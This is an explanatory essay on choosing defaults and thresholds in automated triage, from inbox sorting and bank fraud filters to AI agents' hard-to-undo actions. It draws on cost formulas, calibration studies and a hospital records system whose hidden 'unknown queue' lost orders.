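# Fail-safe defaults in automated triage: what to do with uncertain items and actions that are hard to undo

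## What a triage default is, and why hidden errors last longer than visible ones

Triage means sorting incoming items by how much attention they need and sending each to a queue, a person or an automatic action. In automated triage, software does the sorting. Email providers use it for messages, hospitals for scans, public agencies for benefit claims, video platforms for uploads, and developers of AI agents for the actions their agents propose. There are usually far more items than people can check, so many never reach a person. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance what happens to items the software cannot sort, actions that would be hard to undo, and anything that arrives while the software is broken.

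Inbox sorting is a familiar example of automated triage. *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026) describes handing an overfull inbox to AI agents and predicts that people will excuse unanswered mail by saying the agent never flagged it. Google's Priority Inbox, a Gmail feature from 2010, is an older and simpler sorter. It gave every message a score, which *The Learning Behind Gmail Priority Inbox* (Aberdeen, Pacovsky and Slater) defines as the probability that the user will act on the message within a set time, for example by opening it or replying. The software treated a message as important if its score was above a threshold, the score at which a system changes what it does with an item.

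Suppose a sorter of this type has a threshold of 0.5. A colleague's reply scores 0.94 and goes to the top of the screen. The sorter has surfaced it, which means putting it where a responsible person will see it. A shop's newsletter scores 0.03 and is hidden, which means it goes into a folder that nobody opens unless they are searching for something. An automatic notice that a hospital appointment has moved to Tuesday scores 0.31 and lands in the same folder. This is a miss, an item that mattered but that the system treated as if it did not. A sales pitch with a chatty subject line scores 0.62 and appears beside the colleague's reply, which makes it a false alarm. The false alarm is a visible error because someone who can correct it will see it. The miss is a hidden error, which the patient will probably not discover until after the appointment.

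Now a message arrives from an unknown sender, in a language the model has rarely processed, and the score is meaningless. The default is what the sorter does with a message when no rule or confident judgement decides the matter. Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) observe in *Principles of Computer System Design* that most users won't change defaults, and conclude that defaults should therefore be safe. For an inbox, it is not obvious which choice is safe.

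### Where "fail-safe defaults" comes from

Computer security has had an answer since the 1970s, which is to base protection on permission rather than exclusion. A file stays closed to everyone until somebody lists the people who may open it. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, put this first among five design principles drawn from Multics, an MIT system on which many people shared one computer and stored their files. A year later Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, called the principle "fail-safe defaults" and credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it in 1965.

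Saltzer and Schroeder argue for denying access by default partly because nobody in a large system thinks carefully about every file, and a forgotten file is safer closed than open. They also consider what happens after a programming mistake. An error in a mechanism that grants permissions tends to refuse someone who should have access, and that person notices and complains. An error in a mechanism that lists exclusions tends to admit someone who should be kept out, which inconveniences no one, so the error may last as long as the system runs. Under a related principle, that designs should be small and simple, they add that normal use won't reveal such errors because it doesn't include attempts at improper access. Someone has to look for them by reading the software line by line.

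Saltzer allowed exceptions to the principle. Multics let a user give a whole project access to a file and then exclude one member by name. In a footnote, Saltzer concedes that this breaks the rule and mentions the reason for the rule, "the risk of undetected errors". Multics had the feature anyway because listing every other member of the project one by one would have been inconvenient.

A later review, *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. People inside can leave through it in an emergency, but outsiders cannot come in. The door's safe state therefore depends on which side a person is on.

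An inbox sorter that follows "deny by default" hides every message it cannot place. The recipient does not know the message exists and the sender assumes it arrived, so nobody complains. If the sorter lets a sales pitch through by mistake, the recipient sees it at the top of the screen within the hour. In an inbox, then, mistaken denials are the hidden errors, and the default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for files would accumulate the kind of error they wanted to avoid. Their reason for recommending it still holds, but it supports a different rule here: other things being equal, the default should be the one whose mistakes reach someone who can correct them.

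The swap is common in triage but not universal. An uploader can see a video platform's refusal when the platform sends notice that it has removed a film, whereas an insurer may never discover that it approved a fraudulent claim. Errors also differ in how easily they can be undone, and detecting one helps only if there is still time to undo the damage. If an AI agent sends a confidential file to the wrong address, someone may notice within a minute and still be unable to repair the harm.

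### What a complaint log leaves out

Hidden errors also distort the evidence operators use to judge their own systems. For example, a hypothetical mail filter might make 20 misses (important messages hidden) and 20 false alarms (junk let through) a day. Users see and report all 20 false alarms but discover only 2 of the misses, perhaps because a sender telephoned to ask why there was no answer. The operator's log then shows 20 complaints about false alarms and 2 about misses. An operator who trusted the log would raise the threshold for showing mail, so the filter would hide more of it.

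Suppose the operator does so, each step up roughly halves the false alarms and doubles the misses, and users still report one miss in ten.

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | All errors | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 20 | 20 | 40 | 22 |
| Raised once | 40 | 10 | 50 | 14 |
| Raised twice | 80 | 5 | 85 | 13 |
| Raised three times | 160 | 2 | 162 | 18 |

The third row looks best by complaints, which have fallen by two fifths, but errors have more than doubled. If users report a share *a* of the misses *M* and a share *b* of the false alarms *F*, the log contains *aM + bF* complaints. An operator who minimises that sum behaves as though a miss mattered only *a/b* times as much as a false alarm, which here is a tenth. Few people would say that a lost hospital appointment matters a tenth as much as a glance at a sales pitch. Multiplying the reported misses by ten would correct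 the log, but the operator does not know the factor and can find it only by reading some of the hidden mail.

Priority Inbox contained a similar loop. When a user's corrections ran consistently in one direction, Google immediately adjusted that user's threshold. Aberdeen and colleagues valued the corrections as true evaluations of importance, but warned that they were biased because they came largely from classification errors. They also report that this tuning made the rate of misses three to four times the rate of false alarms. That fits the invented table, though it doesn't prove the same mechanism. Their measure counted every message a user opened as important, but people open plenty of mail that they find merely interesting, so many of the recorded misses were probably not misses to the user. Some users may also have wanted a shorter list.

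Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, provides a cleaner measurement from outside email. The study took 35,618 LinkedIn job postings that a small language model had labelled as remote or not, and compared the labels with what the employers had entered and with what the postings said. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the non-remote jobs as remote, but it missed 55% of the remote jobs, so its recall (the share of relevant items a system finds) was 45%. The usual check measures precision, by reading a sample of the flagged items and counting how many are right. This label would have passed that check easily, and reading more of the flagged postings would not have revealed the missed jobs.

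The half of remote jobs that the model missed was also skewed toward better-paid ones. The model caught postings that said "remote" near the top of a short text but missed those that said so once in a long one, and employers write longer postings for better-paid jobs. The missed jobs paid roughly 8% more than comparable ones the model caught. An analyst who trusted the labels would have estimated the pay premium for remote work at about 9%, when the corrected figure is about 15%, and labelling a million more postings would not have closed the gap.

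This result comes from one dataset and a model of only 7 billion parameters; a stronger model would presumably miss fewer. Farahat also shows that when errors are random and the category is rare, false positives cause most of the error in this kind of estimate, so an auditor has to read from both piles to know whether that applies. Reading from the unflagged pile takes the most work because it holds nearly all the records and the misses are scattered through it. In the largest group of unflagged postings, each one read had to represent about 300 records.

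### Learning only from what gets through

Most sorters learn from what happens to the items they handle, so a hidden error can lead to more errors of the same kind. Computer scientists have studied this problem since Helmbold, Littlestone and Long's *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992), which the same three followed with a fuller treatment, *Apple tasting* (2000). In the standard model of online learning, a learner predicts an item's class and then finds out the right answer, whatever the prediction was. In apple tasting, the learner finds out only after accepting the item. Someone who puts an apple back without biting it never learns whether it was good, and may go on putting back good apples of the same kind forever. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) gives hiring as a practical example, since a company learns much more about the candidates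 it interviews than about those whose applications it only reads.

The solution is to taste some apples that one expects to be bad. Suppose a learner believes a certain kind of apple is bad, will meet *n* of them, and tastes a random fraction *q* anyway. If the belief is right, the learner wastes about *qn* bites. If it is wrong, the learner passes up about 1/*q* good apples before tasting one and discovering the mistake. Making *q* smaller reduces the first loss but increases the second, and the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *q* = 1/√*n*. With 10,000 apples, the learner should taste one in a hundred, which leads to about 100 errors either way. Tasting one in a thousand would save 90 bites if the belief is right, but if it is wrong, the learner would miss about 1,000 good apples, and never tasting any could mean missing all 10,000.

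The square root also appears beyond the toy version. Devale and colleagues let the learner choose the order in which to consider the apples, as a shopper at a market can, and prove that for a large class of problems the worst-case number of mistakes still grows roughly as √*n*. Some simpler problems cause only a fixed number of mistakes, while in the hardest ones the mistakes grow in proportion to *n*, so the learner keeps making them at about the same rate.

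STAP, an algorithm from the original apple-tasting work, follows this recipe. *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance* (2020) uses it to decide when a learning program should ask an expert and when it can rely on a simple rule of thumb. STAP still asks the expert about a random sample of the cases in which it expects the two to agree. Mail filters can need fewer such checks than the theory suggests. Sculley's *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) found that when users never open their spam folder, the missing feedback can severely impair some classic learning methods. The apple-tasting remedy worked but often asked for more labels than it needed, and methods that concentrate on borderline items did better with fewer labels.

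The same gap affects anyone who evaluates a system from records of past decisions, where it is known as the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, because judges chose them, partly on impressions that no file records. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. If a loan officer had approved someone the model would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but if the officer had refused someone the model would have approved, there was no loan and therefore no repayment record.

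A refused loan applicant knows about the refusal, just as a user of the shared computer at MIT knows about being locked out of a file. The user can show that the lock is wrong, but the applicant cannot show that the loan would have been repaid, so the error can stay hidden even when the refusal is visible. D'Amour adds that the two errors fall on different parties. The lender loses money on a bad loan, which everyone can see, while the applicant bears most of the loss from a good loan that was never made. The lender runs the system and sees its own losses more easily than the applicant's.

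Two methods partly make up for the missing records. Lakkaraju and colleagues use differences in leniency between judges. An evaluator takes the defendants whom a lenient judge released, has the model select the riskiest for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares the outcomes. Every outcome in the comparison is recorded because every defendant in it was released. The method cannot assess people whom even the lenient judge detained. D'Amour describes later work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that bounds the unknown outcomes by assuming first that all of them would have been bad, and then that all would have been good. The gap between the bounds grows with the share of cases that people refused and the model would accept. In a message sorter, those cases are the messages that the current version hides and a better version would show, so the records are least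 informative about a change that an operator might want to make.

Retraining can make a model more confident in rejecting people whose outcomes it has no data on. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Applicants fall into two groups, one with 90% of the people and the other with 10%, and every applicant is good. The model has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and a maximum *B*. It gives the small group the score θ and the large group −θ, and accepts anyone who scores zero or more. With full information the best θ is 0, and everyone is accepted. But if θ starts even slightly above 0, the model accepts only the small group. All of them turn out well, so retraining on the accepted cases pushes θ up to *B*. After one round, the model gives 90% of applicants the lowest possible score and wrongly rejects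 them all, yet its record on the people it accepted shows no errors.

The proof uses an artificial model, in which one number must score two groups in opposite directions, so it shows how bad matters can get rather than how bad they usually are. But the conditions it relies on are common. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes the mechanism as a product, in which the frequency of a type of item in the training data is proportional to how often it arrives times the probability that the gate lets it through. If that probability is zero, the system never observes the outcome and never corrects the score. Adding randomness among the items above the cut-off does not help, because those below it still never pass. The paper's remedy is to give every item at least a small probability of passing, like occasionally biting an unpromising apple in the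 earlier example.

Under the training rule that Aberdeen and colleagues give for Priority Inbox, a message lowers the scores of similar messages if the user had a chance to see it but did not act on it within some number of days. The rule does not distinguish a message the user looked at and did not want from one the user overlooked because the sorter had ranked it low. Aberdeen and colleagues found that accuracy was 2 or 3% higher among active users of the feature, and attributed this to how the feature presented the mail. People open the messages a sorter shows them, which makes its predictions of what they will open more accurate.

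### The price of looking

These are all reasons to surface more items. The main objection is that surfacing takes human attention, which sorting is meant to save. Aberdeen and colleagues compared Google employees who received similar amounts of mail and found that the roughly 2,000 who used Priority Inbox spent 6% less time reading mail overall and 13% less time reading unimportant mail.

The objection also applies to the argument about detection. People notice a surfaced error only if they look, and they tend to stop looking after seeing one harmless item after another. When the items are requests for permission, this is called approval fatigue. Before using agents, Siegler emptied the inbox every day by swiping each message away to return later, and probably spent more time managing email than answering it. Siegler probably didn't read many of those messages, even though all of them had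 surfaced.

Suppose a filter hides 1,000 messages a day and 20 of them matter. At ten seconds each, a person would need two and three-quarter hours a day to read them all and find those 20. Reading a random 1% would take under two minutes a day and turn up a miss about every five days. Over some months, that is enough to correct the complaint log and give the model examples to learn from, but the other misses would stay hidden. Whether to surface more depends on how much harm a miss does compared with the effort of ten seconds of reading, and on how many messages a person will read before giving up, so the decision requires figures for both.

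## How to set a threshold from costs, confidence and the chance of undoing a mistake

A threshold comes from comparing the average cost of each possible decision. A bank's fraud filter is a convenient example because its costs are in money. The items that matter here are fraudulent payments, and for each payment the filter estimates *p*, the probability of fraud. The bank can let the payment through unchecked (equivalent to hiding it), pay an analyst to check it, or block it automatically.

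Suppose a check costs *r* = $1, a missed fraud costs *L* = $500, and wrongly blocking an honest customer costs *F* = $50. Assume for now that the analyst is always right and that correct decisions cost nothing. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, hiding it costs *pL* on average, blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*F* on average, and checking it always costs *r*.

| Probability of fraud | Hide | Check | Block | Cheapest |
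|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.50 | $1 | $49.95 | Hide |
| 1% | $5 | $1 | $49.50 | Check |
| 50% | $250 | $1 | $25 | Check |
| 99% | $495 | $1 | $0.50 | Block |

Hiding is cheaper than checking when *pL* is less than *r*, so the lower threshold is *r*/*L*, or 0.2%. Blocking is cheaper than checking when (1 − *p*)*F* is less than *r*, so the upper threshold is 1 − *r*/*F*, or 98%. A person decides on payments that score between the two thresholds, in the review band. This band is wide, but the workload depends on how many payments fall inside it. If 99 payments in 100 score below 0.2%, the analysts check at most one in 100.

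The basic reason to surface uncertain items is that checking one can cost less than hiding it. For example, a payment that is 99% likely to be legitimate still goes to an analyst if the check costs one dollar and hiding the payment costs five dollars on average.

The case for human review weakens as checks get more expensive. As *r* rises, the two thresholds move toward each other and meet when *r*/*L* + *r*/*F* = 1, which with these losses happens when a check costs about $45. Beyond that point there is no review band, and asking a person is never the cheapest choice, however uncertain the filter's estimate. The bank should then use a single threshold of *F*/(*L* + *F*), or 9.1%, and block everything above it. The band also disappears if either error is cheap enough, since a check should not cost more than the mistake it prevents. *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis* (Pietraszek,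 2005) derived the same limit for classifiers that can leave an item unclassified, in the case where an expert's time costs the same whatever the item turns out to be.

### Where the formulas come from

*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces the formal analysis of classifiers that can decline to decide to two papers by Chow, from 1957 and 1970. The later one, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes an optimal rule for rejecting items (leaving them undecided) and relates the rejection rate to the error rate. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule for the case in which every error costs 1 and every rejection costs *c*, with *c* below one half. The classifier decides only if its probability for some answer is above 1 − *c*. If *c* = 0.2 and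 the question is yes-or-no, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Setting *L* = *F* = 1 and *r* = *c* in the bank's formulas gives the same thresholds, and the band between them exists only if *c* is below one half.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues also point out that the rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, true probabilities of 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. An error in *p* does harm only when it moves an item across a threshold.

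A second line of work deals with unequal costs. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets it out for classifiers that must always decide. Elkan observes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. In the example, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent transaction and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a legitimate one. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 transaction if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 transaction if it is above 4%. Using one threshold for all items is a simplification, and a poor one when the stakes vary a lot from item to item.

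### Reviewers who miss things, and queues that fill up

Assuming a perfect analyst makes checking look better than it is. Suppose analysts catch only a share *h* of the frauds they see, and never accuse an honest customer. Checking then costs *r* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L*, because the bank still loses *L* on each fraud that an analyst passes. This is less than *pL* only when *p* is above *r*/(*hL*). The lower threshold rises from 0.2% to 0.25% with *h* = 0.8, and to 0.4% with *h* = 0.5.

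The upper threshold moves much further. Automatic blocking is now cheaper than checking when *p* is above (*F* − *r*)/(*F* + (1 − *h*)*L*). That threshold is still 98% for a perfect analyst, but it drops to 65% for one who catches 95% of frauds and to 33% for one who catches 80%. It drops this much because each fraud the analyst misses costs ten times as much as wrongly blocking a customer. The calculation probably underestimates analysts, because it assumes they catch the same share of frauds at every score. They will presumably look harder at a payment if they know it scored 90%.

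Near the lower threshold, the same assumption is probably too generous. Only one in 500 payments there is fraudulent, so approval fatigue is likely to reduce *h*. If a bank lowers its threshold to catch more fraud, its analysts may miss more of the fraud they review.

The cost of a check also changes during the day. When 200 payments are waiting, each new one takes time that the others need. If this raises *r* to $5, the lower threshold rises to 1% and the upper one falls to 90%. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) calculate how the threshold changes with the queue for a system in which a language model answers questions and can pass them to human experts. The cost of passing on a question is the expert's time plus the extra waiting it is likely to cause. In their experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03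 per round, with a 35% chance that the experts finished one in any round. With those costs and no further questions on the way, the system should pass on a question if the model's answer has less than a 69% chance of being right when the queue is empty, or less than a 9% chance when seven questions are waiting. The queue holds eight, and once it is full the system has to accept the model's answer.

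Some operators cannot put a price on a check but know how many checks their staff can manage. Pietraszek treats this as a cap on the share of items in the review band. If 50,000 payments arrive each day and the analysts can check 500, the band can contain at most 1% of payments, and the bank looks for the pair of thresholds that gives the smallest loss within that limit. The cap implies a price per check, because the bank would get much the same thresholds by raising *r* until only 500 payments were left in the band.

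### What an undo button is worth

So far *L* has been a single number, but the loss from a miss depends on whether someone notices in time to reverse it. Let *d* be the chance that someone notices the error within the undo window, *u* the cost of undoing it and *f* the cost if it stands. Then

*L* = *d*·*u* + (1 − *d*)·*f*.

This way of splitting *L* is an illustration, not an established formula. It separates whether a mistake can be undone from whether anyone will undo it, a distinction that the word "reversible" tends to obscure.

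Suppose the bank can recall a fraudulent transfer for $2 if the customer reports it within the window, and loses $500 otherwise. For a current account whose owner reads every alert, *d* might be 0.9, so *L* is $51.80 and the lower threshold is 1.9%. For a savings account that nobody looks at, *d* might be 0.1, so *L* is $450.20 and the lower threshold is 0.2%. Although a recall costs the same for both accounts, the bank should start checking payments from the savings account at about a ninth of the probability of fraud.

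Making the undo cheaper would hardly help the savings account. If recalling a transfer were free, *L* would fall by only 20 cents, because the account's owner rarely knows to ask for a recall. If the bank sent the owner a letter that raised *d* from 0.1 to 0.2, *L* would fall by about $50.

A longer window for undoing a mistake helps only if someone might notice the mistake in that time. If the owner has a 5% chance of noticing the fraud on any given day, a 7-day window makes *d* about 30% and *L* about $350, while a 30-day window makes *d* about 79% and *L* about $109. Anyone can move a message back out of an archive folder, but its recipient is unlikely to know it is there, so a longer window helps little.

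*F* splits in the same way. Customers whose payments the bank blocks tend to phone, so *d* is high and automatic blocking makes sense at lower probabilities. Suppose a wrongful block costs $3 to lift and $200 if it stands. If 95% of customers phone in time, *F* is $12.85 and the upper threshold is 92%. If the bank sends no notice and only half find out, *F* is about $100 and the threshold is 99%. When an action can't be undone, *F* equals *f*. An AI agent that might wrongly delete files worth $5,000 would need to be 99.98% sure before acting alone. Hardly any classifier can support that figure, so the agent should ask first.

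### Waiting before an irreversible step

Some uncertain items become clearer if the system waits. For instance, a customer may answer a text message about a strange transfer, which checks it without an analyst. If holding an item costs *w* and reveals the truth, the bank should hold it rather than let it through when *pL* exceeds *w*. If the delay costs 25 cents and *L* is $500, the bank should hold any transfer with more than a 0.05% chance of being fraudulent, which is a quarter of the threshold for calling in an analyst.

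Environmental economists developed the general idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the basic model, in which someone has to choose whether to develop a piece of land now or preserve it and decide again in a second period. Development is permanent, and the benefits in the second period are uncertain until it begins.

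As an invented example, suppose the land will be worth 60 in the second period if developed, and either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, if preserved. Someone who must decide now compares 60 with an average of 50 and builds. Someone who waits will preserve the land if it turns out to be worth 100 and build if it doesn't, for an average of 80. The difference of 20 is the option value, so waiting is better unless building at once would earn more than 20 extra in the first period. This result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, because the comparison uses only averages.

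Fisher emphasises that waiting has value only because the decision maker learns something. Without new information, the person who waits faces the same 60 and 50 as before and has given up the first period's income. The OECD likewise treats the chance to learn more as a third condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. This condition is easy to overlook in triage, where a quarantine folder is useful only if a person or system learns more about the items while they are in it. If holding a transfer reveals the truth only with probability *q*, the bank should hold it when *qpL* exceeds *w*. For the savings account whose owner never reads messages, *q* is close to zero, so holding the transfer for a week only delays the loss and inconveniences the honest customers whose transfers the bank also holds.

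### Checking that 90% means 90%

All these formulas need *p* to be calibrated, which means that about 90% of the items given a probability of 90% turn out as predicted. If the filter gives a payment a probability of 0.1% when the true probability is 1%, the bank saves a dollar by skipping the check but loses five dollars on average.

Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting predictions into bins, often ten, and comparing the average probability in each bin with the share of predictions that came true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at questions with four options and always claims 25% confidence gets 0.1875 on average. The Brier score doesn't require an arbitrary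 choice of bins, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration.

Neither measure helps much in checking a threshold of 0.2%. With ten equal bins, 0.2% and 2% both fall in the lowest one, so a tenfold error there is barely visible. The bank would need labels for thousands of payments that score 0.2% to find out whether 0.2% or 0.4% of them are fraudulent. Ten thousand such payments would contain about 20 frauds at the lower rate and 40 at the higher. For payments that score below 0.2%, the bank has to get the labels from a random sample of the hidden pile.

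Fixes for unreliable confidence scores generally adjust the model's output without changing the model. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, mentions two. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by a constant that the developer fits to data the model has not trained on. Conformal methods use past errors to calculate how many answers a set must include to contain the right one, say, 95% of the time. Platt scaling, an older method, fits an S-shaped curve to observed outcomes to convert scores into probabilities.

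These methods can correct scores that are too high or too low, but they cannot make the scores better at telling items apart. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 programming tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each proposed fix and estimated the chance that it worked. With GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% of the fixes worked, while the average estimate was 73%. With Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 22% and 77%. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) for GPT-5.2-Codex from 0.42 to an almost perfect 0.01. But the reviewing agent gave a working fix a higher estimate than a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Rescaling doesn't change that figure because it keeps the estimates in the same order. Most fixes end up with a probability near 35%, so a threshold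 will surface nearly all of them or nearly none.

Kaddour and colleagues had some success when they instead told the reviewing agent to look for bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 55% to 64% and Gemini from 51% to 57%, but with only 100 tasks, neither gain was statistically significant. GPT-5.2-Codex did not improve.

### Asking a language model how sure it is

A triage system built on a language model can ask the model for its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works by putting 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from 2025 and early 2026. A quarter of the questions were unknowable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a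 minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing and reporting chance-level confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of Google's newer models. Larger models did better within each generation, but calibration varies too much for an operator to take it for granted, particularly with the small, cheap models that suit high-volume sorting.

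The confidence reported by the smallest models may be useless for setting a threshold. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters nearly always report close to maximum confidence, whether they are right or wrong. A sorter that referred items to a person only when such a model reported low confidence would rarely refer any. Larger models also have trouble when they judge a whole task instead of a single answer. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five benchmarks, with an expected calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

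A model's internal activations may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy that is almost unrelated to the model's stated confidence, and uses that signal to correct the stated figure. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used internal activations to predict whether agents would complete tasks in three programming environments, and did better than methods that use only the output. Their models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the approach requires access to a model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

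Anyone can, however, ask a model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos and colleagues tested this on two small models, with 20 answers per question. On school mathematics problems, the level of agreement helped indicate whether an answer was right, and for the smaller model it was close to calibrated. On medical exam questions it was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%. In the medical simulations, a system that used the level of agreement without adjusting it incurred 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best system that learned from the experts' corrections.

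### Unfamiliar items and new models

The medical result shows that a score that works on one kind of item can fail on another. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence that models' self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar inputs, which is where they matter most for triage.

A low score can even mean that the classifier did not assess the item. OpenAI's guide *Moderation* describes a service that scores text and images for 13 categories of harmful content, seven of which cover only text. If a developer submits an image alone, the service returns 0 for those seven. A rule that lets through everything below a threshold would treat those zeros as evidence that the image contains no threats or hate speech, for example. To tell an unassessed image from a harmless one, the developer has to write code that checks a separate field in the response, which shows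 the inputs used for each score.

An item without a usable score should therefore count as unknown, not as *p* = 0. The cost formulas can still suggest what to do with it, using the best remaining estimate of *p*, which is the share of similar unscorable items that have mattered in the past. If 1 in 100 of the bank's unscorable payments has proved fraudulent, that is five times the lower threshold of 0.2%, and the bank should check them. If a fault makes thousands of payments unscorable at once, the queue grows and *r* rises, so checking them all may no longer be justified.

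Elkan gives an exact correction for a simpler kind of change, in which the items that matter become more or less common but look the same as before. The operator multiplies the odds from the classifier by the new overall odds and divides by the old overall odds. If fraud rises from 0.1% of payments to 1%, a payment that the filter scores at 0.1% now has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, and the bank should check it instead of letting it through. The correction no longer holds if the new frauds also look different from the old ones.

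A new model needs new score cut-offs even if the payments have not changed. The thresholds that follow from the costs are probabilities, so they stay the same, but the raw scores that correspond to them will shift. Suppose that payments which scored 0.9 on the old model were fraudulent 98% of the time, and that the same payments score 0.8 on the new one. If the bank keeps its cut-off at 0.9, analysts will receive payments that the system used to block. If the new model's scores run higher instead, the bank will block more honest customers. OpenAI says in its guide that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, and that policies based on the scores may need recalibration. Recalibrating takes a fresh sample of labelled items for each new version, including some from the hidden pile.

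*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probabilities are exact, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes when they contain errors. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), calls the rule inappropriate for confidence scores estimated from data, as they are in practically every real system. Operators can still use the formulas to find a starting point, but should then test higher and lower thresholds on labelled items and choose the ones with the lowest total cost.

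### Selective prediction and learning to defer

Two research fields look for ways to leave hard cases to people without assigning a cost to every outcome by hand. In selective prediction, the operator sets a maximum error rate for the items the system decides alone, and the method lets the system decide as many items as it can within that limit. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that this avoids stating the cost of a rejection, which is difficult in some applications. Triage operators need to choose the error rate carefully. If 0.1% of payments are fraudulent, a filter that lets every payment through has an error rate of 0.1%, which meets a 1% target even though the filter misses every fraud. In the second field, screening research papers, tools therefore often set the threshold to guarantee a level of recall (the share of relevant papers found) instead.

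Learning to defer accounts for the expert's ability as well as the model's uncertainty, since sending an item to someone who is just as likely to get it wrong doesn't help. The condition for consulting an expert in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) is that the expected reduction in loss must exceed the fee. For a payment that the bank would otherwise let through, the expected reduction is *phL* and the fee is *r*, which again gives the lower threshold of *r*/(*hL*).

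Much of this work assumes conditions that a working triage system rarely meets. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) relies on labelled examples that include the experts' answers and on a mix of items that stays the same. It also warns that people may rely too much on imperfect experts. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions by allowing experts to come and go and their reliability to change over time.

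Saketos and colleagues deal with one-sided feedback, as in apple tasting, but here questions also wait in a queue before an expert answers them. If their system used the plain average of past results, a few lucky early results at some confidence level could lead it to accept every later answer at that level. Their method instead uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy, which moves up toward the average as reviews come in, so the system asks often at first and less often later. The worst-case loss from learning again grows roughly with the square root of the number of items.

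## A hospital records system that hid the orders it could not deliver

Many triage systems use rules rather than probabilities, and they too need a default for items that no rule covers. On 24 October 2020, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) started using a new electronic records system at its hospital in Spokane, Washington. Clinicians used it to order scans, tests and appointments. When the software could not match an order to a place that would carry it out, it put the order in a list called the "unknown queue", which the hospital's staff did not know existed. The fault was in this default, and better calibration would not have helped because the routing rule used no statistical model.

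The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) investigated the queue and published its findings in *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events of Patient Harm* (2022). By June 2021, the software had failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders.

### How an order went missing

To order a follow-up appointment, a clinician had to choose a location from a drop-down menu. The supplier, Cerner (which Oracle bought in June 2022), was responsible for linking each type of order to the locations that could handle it. But the menu also offered unlinked locations. If the clinician picked one, the software accepted the signature, showed the order as complete and sent it to the unknown queue. The clinic did not receive the order, and the clinician had no reason to suspect a problem.

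The department's older records system alerted the clinician to the same mistake and rejected the signature. The clinician was best placed to fix the error, because they knew what the patient needed and still had the record open. In the new system, no one learned of the error unless someone later asked why nothing had happened.

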